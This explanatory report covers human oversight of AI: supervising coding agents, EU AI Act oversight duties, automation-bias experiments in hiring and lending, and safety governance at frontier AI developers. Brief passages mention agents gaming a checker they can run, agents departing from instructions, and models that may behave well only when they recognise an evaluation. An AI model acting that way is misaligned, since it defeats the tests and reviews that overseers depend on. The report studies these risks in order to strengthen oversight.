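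This protection works even if every reviewer was tired or misinformed. But it catches only faults that quickly affect something the company measures. A security hole could pass every stage unnoticed, and rollback can't recover data that has already leaked. Reviewers' time is therefore best spent on faults that would stay hidden after release. A rule that sends every AI-assisted change to a few senior engineers would leave them less time for that.

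### Skills for supervising a coding agent

- **Knowing what a correct result looks like.** In Anthropic's expertise study, most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level, so a supervisor needs a sound working knowledge of the subject more than complete mastery.
- **Setting limits and dividing the work.** The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found small, separately testable tasks easier to review. This is their own account, and nobody measured how many faults it prevented.
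- **Giving technically specific instructions.** Students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues who translated requirements into code terms answered 74% of the questions about their code correctly. Those who copied the requirements into the prompt answered 65%, despite similar scores on the earlier quiz. Only nine students used the more specific style, so this is a tentative result.
- **Designing tests.** A supervisor has to think of cases the agent may have overlooked and keep some tests out of its reach, given what *Building to the Test* found about agents that can run their own checker.
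- **Comparing the plan with the changes.** Developers reported agents that departed from their instructions, so reading the plan alone is not enough for important code.
- **Noticing when a run has gone wrong, and starting again.** Some developers treated an unusually long run as a warning sign. One found that correcting the agent halfway seldom got it back on track, and that it was better to stop, rewrite the prompt and restart.
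- **Programming without the agent.** The experiments by Balepur and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin both suggest that people learn less when they delegate the coding, which is a reason to protect time for unaided work, especially for beginners.
- **Planning for missed faults.** Amazon's account of an error that spread too far supports knowing how to release a change in stages, what to measure at each stage and how to undo it.

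## What EU law asks of people who oversee high-risk AI

Amazon could decide for itself which code changes needed a second reviewer, but the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to rank job applicants. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

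Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and an annex to the Act lists these uses, which include hiring, education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties.

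### What the provider builds and whom the deployer assigns

Article 14 applies to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current law, lists what the system must allow an overseer to do:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
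- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely.

The provider can build these measures into the product or tell the deployer how to carry them out. It has to do only what is appropriate and proportionate, so a tool with little autonomy may need less than one that acts by itself.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

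Neither article places duties on the overseer personally or defines how much competence is "necessary". Many companies have exploited this vagueness, perhaps unintentionally. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked about oversight tend to point to an organisation chart. A chart may show who has authority over a system, but not whether that person could recognise a mistake.

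Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act is wrong to make only the provider responsible for addressing it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and accountability, which also affect how far people defer to a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer should share the duty, because Article 26 requires the training that Article 14's list makes necessary. They also worry that providers will simply add a warning notice. Their concern is reasonable, since the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no detectable effect in Skitka's experiment.

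The duty would also be hard to enforce. One bad decision cannot prove automation bias, because an overseer may have had good reasons to accept the system's output and still been wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions in which people worked, including the times recorded in the logs. For example, if a recruiter confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes, an average of three seconds each, an expert could treat that pace as evidence of automation bias without knowing which rejections were mistakes.

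The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception could remove the second check where people most need it, because a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

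Even where the rule applies, its value depends on how the two people work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes two arrangements. One person can review the other's decision, or both can judge at the same time without knowing what the other thinks. The EDPS favours the second as a way to limit the influence of the first judgement. But both people would normally still see the match the system proposed, and Skitka's pairs, who shared an aid, did no better than people working alone.

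### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It sets new dates but does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone system, such as a hiring tool | From 2 December 2027 |
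| AI in a regulated product | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market before its date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| System already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems is generous. If a provider sells the first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the requirements. Providers update AI products often, so the exemption may be short-lived, but that depends on which updates the authorities consider significant.

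The regulation could also narrow Article 14 for AI in products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does. It can then limit the Act's requirements in those cases, but it can't do this for stand-alone systems.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems. Secondary accounts disagree about how it has changed, but the official text keeps the companies' duty and weakens it. The original version, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among people who operate AI for them. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The new article also requires the Commission and national governments to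 help, for instance by publishing practical examples.

Article 4 already required only a company's best efforts. The amendment removed the standard those efforts had to aim for. It does not affect Article 26, so a deployer will not be able to cite Article 4 to excuse an untrained overseer of a high-risk system. Until December 2027, however, the weakened Article 4 is the only general requirement on staff skills in the Act that applies.

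### The unfinished technical standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a technical standard on human oversight, which is supposed to explain what effective oversight involves in practice. If the EU publishes the standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, lists 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the end of the public consultation.

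The standard will probably help providers more than deployers. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as applicable to any sector and intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Deployers may get more from the Article 26 guidelines that the amending regulation requires the Commission to write. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has already issued its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

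The Commission blames the delays to the AI standards largely on a shortage of technical experts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary procedure. If a draft does well in its consultation, they skip the final vote and hold any comments for the next edition. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a serious weakness that a reader spots during the consultation may remain until the second edition.

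Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to the latest research on automation bias. That seems wiser than a fixed list of measures, since several plausible remedies have failed in experiments. But it would leave companies less certain about what to do, and certainty is the main thing they want from a standard.

### A recruiter and a ranking tool

Suppose the supermarket chain receives 400 applications for trainee manager posts. The tool recommends 40 people for interview, and a recruiter has to approve the list. What would she need to be a competent overseer?

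The EDPS's profile of an operator, its word for an overseer, requires expertise in the field and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to preventing unfair or harmful results. Elsewhere, its guidance says the organisation must provide training, time and authority. This division is sensible because even a conscientious expert can do little with only three seconds to review each application.

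Her intentions matter here because the chain loses very little when the tool rejects a good applicant, while the applicant loses a chance at a job. The chain has 40 others to interview and will never find out what it missed. A recruiter who thinks only about filling the posts has no reason to look at the 360 rejections.

**Knowledge.** She must know what the job requires, what information the tool uses, and which applicants it tends to misjudge. For example, the tool might treat a two-year career break as a sign of unreliability or fail to recognise a foreign qualification. The EDPS recommends showing trainees real cases of system failure. These should include both good applicants the tool rejected and poor ones it recommended, because in the Berlin experiments, practice with one kind of failure did little to prepare people for the other. A wrongly rejected applicant is like a missed alarm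 because nothing on the screen draws attention to the error.

At three minutes each, reading all 360 rejected applications would take 18 hours, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. Reading a random sample of 60 would take three hours. If the tool had wrongly rejected 18 people, the sample would include three of them on average, with about a 97% chance of including at least one. Correcting those three decisions would still leave 15 people wrongly rejected, a limit of sampling that the EDPS warns about. The sample is therefore useful mainly as a test, and the recruiter needs a rule for what to do next, such as reading the remaining rejections if she finds two mistakes.

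**Information.** She should be able to open the full application, not just a score and a summary. She should also see the results for different groups, although she may learn very little from one list of candidates. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75%, which is below the promised minimum. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100%.

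Twenty applicants are too few to show whether the tool is biased. If it selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Someone above the recruiter therefore has to collect results from many vacancies, using logs that have been kept long enough. Even then, the ratio between the two selection rates is not enough to determine whether the tool discriminates unlawfully. Laux and Ruschemeier note that EU courts have relied more on context than on statistics, so the recruiter cannot treat the provider's 80% threshold as the law.

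She must have the authority to add a rejected applicant, discard the ranking, and pause the tool without first persuading the manager who wants the posts filled. Her employer should also not judge her by how quickly she approves lists. As an example of what can go wrong otherwise, the EDPS describes Polish job centres, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

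The chain could test all of this by inserting a few strong, invented applications that the tool ranks low. Airports do something similar with X-ray screeners, using software that adds fictitious weapons to images of real bags at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The recruiter would get feedback that ordinary hiring almost never gives, since rejected applicants don't get a chance to show that she was wrong.

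### Overseers with fair and biased advice

The Act assumes that a suitable person, properly supported, will reduce the harm a system does. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested part of this assumption by studying discrimination in hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an online experiment in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking.

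The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and received a loan that they could repay generously or keep. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Those in human resources "hired" people for the adding task, and those in banking "lent" them money. Both groups of professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

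The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The fair hiring model was 84.5% accurate and the generic one 91.3%, but the researchers had no separate data to test either model on, so they may have overestimated both figures.

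Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality gap did not. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

They did not follow either one closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. So people can overrule a system often and still absorb its bias, because they don't necessarily overrule it in the cases where it is unfair. A company that counts overrides as proof that its recruiters think for themselves could easily miss this.

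The experiment is also relevant to the requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias. The researchers had told people with the generic AI that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This warning did not stop the AI from influencing them. It may have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no group without the warning for comparison.

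HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from the University of Washington. Volunteers chose three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI advice. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so volunteers had little besides the advice to help them choose. This may have made the advice more influential than in the European experiment.

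Applying the European result to the law requires care, because the professionals earned money for choosing applicants who performed well and nothing for being fair. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI completely, including the one that discriminated. A recruiter whose employer has told her to prevent discrimination, and has given her the means to do it, might behave differently. But many real recruiters work under incentives much like those in the experiment.

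Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and said they rarely learned whether a decision had been right. The EDPS cites the finding about employers' interests alongside the experimental results, but that finding comes only from these 13 volunteers. The experiment did not vary company norms, so the size of their effect is unknown.

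An Australian case suggests that it can be large. From 2016 to 2019, a government system called Robodebt compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because management's targets rewarded the number issued rather than their accuracy. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that companies should reinforce fairness as a norm and monitor the outcomes of human and AI decisions together. If overseers do follow their employer's priorities, changing those priorities may improve oversight more than another hour of training on cognitive bias.

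### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined a broader version of the same assumption, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each experiment, it compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It did worse mainly on decision tasks, and relatively better when people were creating something, such as text.

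Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are better at the task can also tell when to ignore the AI. If so, overseeing AI gets harder as the AI improves, even if the overseer's skills stay the same.

These experiments mostly predate today's systems, and the newer results are mixed. In Goh's trial, doctors using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone, and people added almost nothing to Anthropic's automated check on dangerous commands. However, human code reviewers caught many bugs that an AI agent had missed. An organisation therefore has to measure what its own overseers add, because it can't infer this from their general competence or the quality of the AI.

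Article 14 aims mainly to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than to raise average accuracy. A recruiter who slightly lowers the average quality of the shortlist but stops the tool from excluding disabled applicants may therefore be serving the law's purpose. But how often she stops such exclusions should be measured rather than assumed.

### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

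Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded from the evidence that people cannot reliably do what the policies require of them, such as noticing an algorithm's errors, weighing its advice properly and correcting its biases. He also argues that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, a vendor can say that its product only gives advice, and nobody has to show that the algorithm was fit for use.

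Data protection law may give organisations another reason to put a person into the process, whether or not that person changes anything, because it gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The EDPS notes that a decision is in effect automated if the person accepts the output because a machine produced it. It also warns organisations not to treat oversight as a safety net for defective algorithms.

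Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency that could not show that its overseers catch errors would have to redesign the process or give up the algorithm.

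The AI Act doesn't rely on overseers alone. It also sets requirements for matters such as data quality and accuracy, and Article 14 makes overseers particularly responsible for the risks that remain after the provider has met them. Green's criticism therefore applies less strongly to the Act than to a policy in which human review is the only safeguard. It still applies, though, because a provider that expects overseers to deal with the remaining risks may be less thorough about reducing them.

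Another answer is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, also considers fairness as accountability and empathy. A rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision and to listen to an explanation of a career break. This is a good argument for having a person who can reconsider the case. It doesn't justify having a reviewer confirm 200 rejections in ten minutes, because she offers neither accountability nor empathy.

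The EDPS summarises a proposal by Laux that is closer to a compromise. He would build distrust of overseers into the institution, on the principle that democracies earn trust by planning for error and self-interest among officials. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's mandate, allow legal challenges, and publish the results of tests on how well the oversight works. This keeps human oversight but accepts much of Green's case against assuming that it works. One weakness is that rotation can remove an overseer just as she has learned where the system fails.

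Green wrote about governments, and his demand for democratic approval is hard to apply to a private company such as a supermarket. The nearest equivalent in the Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but it does not give workers a veto. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still permits national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better when employers use AI.

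His demand for evidence would be much easier to extend to companies. Before selling the ranking tool, the provider could give trial recruiters lists with known mistakes and report how many they found, how long they took and what training they had. The supermarket could repeat the test with its own staff. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires this, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 is meaningless unless somebody checks whether the measures work. On that reading, a provider with no such results would struggle to show that it had complied.

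## Who is responsible for safety inside a frontier AI developer

The supermarket's ranking tool may run on a general-purpose model that a third company trained. If that model can also help criminals break into a hospital's computers, the recruiter can do nothing about it, so the model's developer has to catch the problem, preferably before release. The AI Act therefore gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models a separate duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

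In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet this duty. Commitment 8 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, covers who inside the company is responsible for what.

### Four responsibilities

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the Code's model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
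| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, assessing the risks and checking how the owners manage them | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors as appropriate |

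The heads of research and product own the risk because they can change how the company trains and sells the model. They also have strong reasons to release it, so the executive who monitors risk must not run research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk. In Uber's self-driving division, by contrast, the head of operations also filled the safety role.

Even companies that sign don't have to use this exact arrangement, but they must clearly define the four responsibilities and assign them to the board, executives, operational teams and any auditors in a way that suits their structure. A company that follows the model in the table, including the separation rule, is presumed to have done this properly. The board must also ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because evaluators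 may need to run an expensive model thousands of times on machines that the product team also wants to use.

Signing the Code is voluntary too. By August 2025 the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign still have the legal duties but can show in other ways that they meet them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

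### One release, from the first test to the regulator

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code wants to release a model on 1 June. In April, its evaluation team has the model attack 20 simulated company networks, and the model breaks into 3. The developer's rules require stronger safeguards once a model can break into 10.

The evaluators have the full record of every attack. They know they had time for only one attempt per network and that the model nearly succeeded on several others. They can delay the release by reporting that the tests are incomplete, but they can't refuse it. If their manager overrules them, they can go to the executive who monitors risk or use an internal reporting channel.

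Their results go into a risk report, which the Code calls a Model Report. It must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation and describe the safety margin the company allowed in case the tests underestimated the model. The report's writer cannot approve or refuse anything, but largely determines what everyone after them reads. A cautious writer would treat 3 out of 20 on a single attempt as uncomfortably close to 10, while one who reports to the head of product might call it a comfortable distance.

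The safety reviewer, who in this case is the executive who monitors risk, reads the draft and asks for the raw records. She has the team repeat the test with ten attempts per network, and this time the model breaks into nine networks. She recommends releasing the model only if its use for security work is limited to vetted customers. The Code doesn't give her a veto, so the company's own rules determine whether the release must wait for her agreement.

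The chief executive sees the report, her recommendation and a competitor's launch date. He can approve the release with or without conditions, postpone it or refuse it. Under the Code, he may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the company itself decides whether they are. He drops the vetting condition because 9 is still below 10.

The reviewer can now appeal to the board's risk committee, if she can reach it without going through him. The board can order a delay and, as a last resort, dismiss him. But the Code does not require directors to vote on each release, and they may receive only a summary that gives the figure of 9 and omits her objection, which would be a poor measuring channel in Rasmussen's terms.

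Outsiders may be involved as evaluators, who test the model, or as auditors, who check whether the company followed its own procedure. An auditor could confirm that the recommendation reached the chief executive and that he recorded his reasons, without judging whether the model is dangerous. Neither can stop the release, but both can report their disagreement. After release, the company generally has to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

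The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives the full report by the day of release. If it thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the rest. So no regulator has to approve the model in advance, whereas an American company needs a licence from the NRC to run a nuclear power reactor. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. A recall would achieve little if the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because other people would already have copies.

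The evaluators, who know the most about the tests, have the least power over the release. Everyone with more power relies on a shorter account of them. How much harm this does depends partly on whether anyone between the evaluators and the chief executive can actually veto the release.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), experts inside the company draft a risk report and collect criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. After deciding, they must promptly share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic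 set up to represent the public interest.

Anthropic's board and trust have to approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. Requiring more approvals here makes sense because competition tempts every developer to make that argument at the same time.

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must get an outside review if a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information an expert would need. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their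 criticism could appear after the decision it concerns. The trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. It gained these powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

The trust's greater power is electing a majority of the board. Anthropic designed the trust to insulate trustees from financial interest in the company, which should help them resist pressure for an early release. That pressure may grow, because Anthropic began presenting a proposed share offering to investors in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

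New shareholders cannot choose a majority of the board as long as the trust elects most of the directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of Anthropic's seven founders. The scaling officer and the directors whom the trust elects are best placed to stop a release he wants. He can also hold releases back himself. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

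Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's own thresholds would allow.

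These arrangements may soon change. OpenAI is reportedly replacing the framework because it no longer suits the company's newest systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, the advisory group may have lost some of the people who supplied its evidence. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and a Californian law, OpenAI still uses the group's recommendations when it documents why it considers a risk acceptable.

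At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases. A council of Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, complements this forum (Google, 2026). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff test whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level" at which it could contribute to severe harm. If the model reaches one, they have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough.

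Google is more willing than Anthropic to consider competitors' models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It can take into account what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest update, criticises the new governance section as thin and the framework as too dependent on internal judgement.

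| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts who draft the risk report | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and, where needed, outside experts who assess the model |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule them | The board, and also the trust if the case depends on competitors | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Senior management of Google, which owns DeepMind |
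| Who must be told | Board, trust and AI Office | Board committee and AI Office | AI Office |

Anthropic's safety reviewer has the strongest formal position of the three, because both the scaling officer and the chief executive must approve the report. But the policy doesn't bar the officer from also running research. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who, like the chief executive, is one of the company's seven founders. Anthropic could still follow the Code's model by giving the monitoring duty to a different executive. OpenAI's advisers are more clearly separate from the decision-makers, who can reject their advice.

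### What directors and reviewers need to know

Commitment 8 sets no qualifications for directors, risk officers or auditors. The imagined release shows why this matters. A director who read that the model had broken into 3 of 20 networks would have needed to ask how many attempts it had. If all the networks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a model that succeeds on 15% of single attempts would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 80% of the time:

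1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The reviewer found 9 out of 20 because some of the networks were beyond the model's abilities, but 3 would not have reassured a director who knew this arithmetic.

Other useful questions are whether the model had the tools a real attacker would use, whether it could have recognised that it was being tested, and whether anyone moved the threshold after seeing the results. A director can ask all of these without being able to train a model, but needs to know how evaluations go wrong. A safety reviewer must also be able to read the raw records, design a better test and estimate how long it would take. She needs enough standing in the company to tell the head of product that the launch must wait.

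Banking rules are stricter on this point. The risk committee of a large US bank holding company must include at least one person with experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The chief risk officer must report directly to both that committee and the chief executive. A similar rule for AI developers would have given the reviewer in the example a guaranteed route to the board.

Anthropic's published requirements are most detailed for external reviewers, who must have significant experience evaluating dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company. The people who do the review must also not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy sets no comparable standard for the scaling officer or the directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the five trustees had backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

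OpenAI describes its advisory group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the safety committee of OpenAI's board since 2024. Google describes the members of its council by their rank in the company.

A board member's biography can show relevant knowledge, but not whether they would spot a weak argument in a long report the week before a launch. A board could test this by giving its members an old risk report with a planted mistake, such as a test result from an earlier version of the model. None of the three companies' safety policies requires such an exercise.

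### When every layer reads the same report

In the imagined release, five of the seven layers depended on the evaluation team's results. Suppose that such a team fails to detect 5% of dangerous capabilities. Four people then read its report, and each overlooks 20% of the dangers that are visible in it. Even if the four readers fail independently, the share of dangerous capabilities that gets through is

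0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20⁴ ≈ 5.2%.

A fifth senior reader's signature would lower this only to about 5.0%. A second team that tested the model by other methods would lower it much further, to about 1.7%, even if its test was fairly poor and missed 30% of what the first team missed.

The same weakness in the evidence could mislead both teams. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would reassure everyone who relied on that kind of test. In another section of the report, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Claude may notice errors that people miss, but it is an odd choice for an independent check on whether Claude models are safe.

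Pay is another shared cause of failure. Many people at a frontier developer, from evaluators to the chief executive, own shares or options that may gain value if a release goes well. The separation rule keeps the monitoring executive out of product development, but she can still hold the same shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain from a release, but they may want their company to win for other reasons.

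Competitive pressure affects everyone at once, like the quarter-end rush in the payment example. The evaluators get less time, the reviewer looks obstructive, and the directors hear that a delay will hand the market to a less careful competitor. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. That commitment applied whatever competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

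That may be true, but outsiders have little means of checking whether the company uses the argument only when it has to.

### Evidence for independent risk officers, auditors and whistleblowers

Banks have used a similar design for decades, with business units that are responsible for the risks they take, a separate department that monitors those risks, and internal auditors who check both. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) measured how strong and independent this monitoring was at US bank holding companies, using an index that included factors such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

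This supports giving the risk officer real status, but it doesn't prove that status caused the difference, since a cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and make safer loans. The British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three-part design had given banks a false sense of security, because risk and audit staff often lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money.

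The evidence on auditors is stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

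Frontier developers mostly still choose their own assessors. Anthropic partly remedies this by requiring the trust to approve its reviewers, since the trust is meant to keep its trustees free of financial interest in the company. In November 2026, OpenAI brought staff from four outside organisations into the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors on site can learn things that a report would omit, which addresses the problem of shared information but does less about OpenAI's power to decide whom to invite back.

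An independent auditor can still examine the wrong thing. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own policy, but the review covers procedure, not outcomes. In Gujarat's audits of industrial pollution, a second measurement could show that the first was false. Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model so directly, and two honest experts may read the same evidence differently.

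Employees can sometimes report problems that auditors never see. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed about 17% of them, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. But most of the employees the researchers could identify said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

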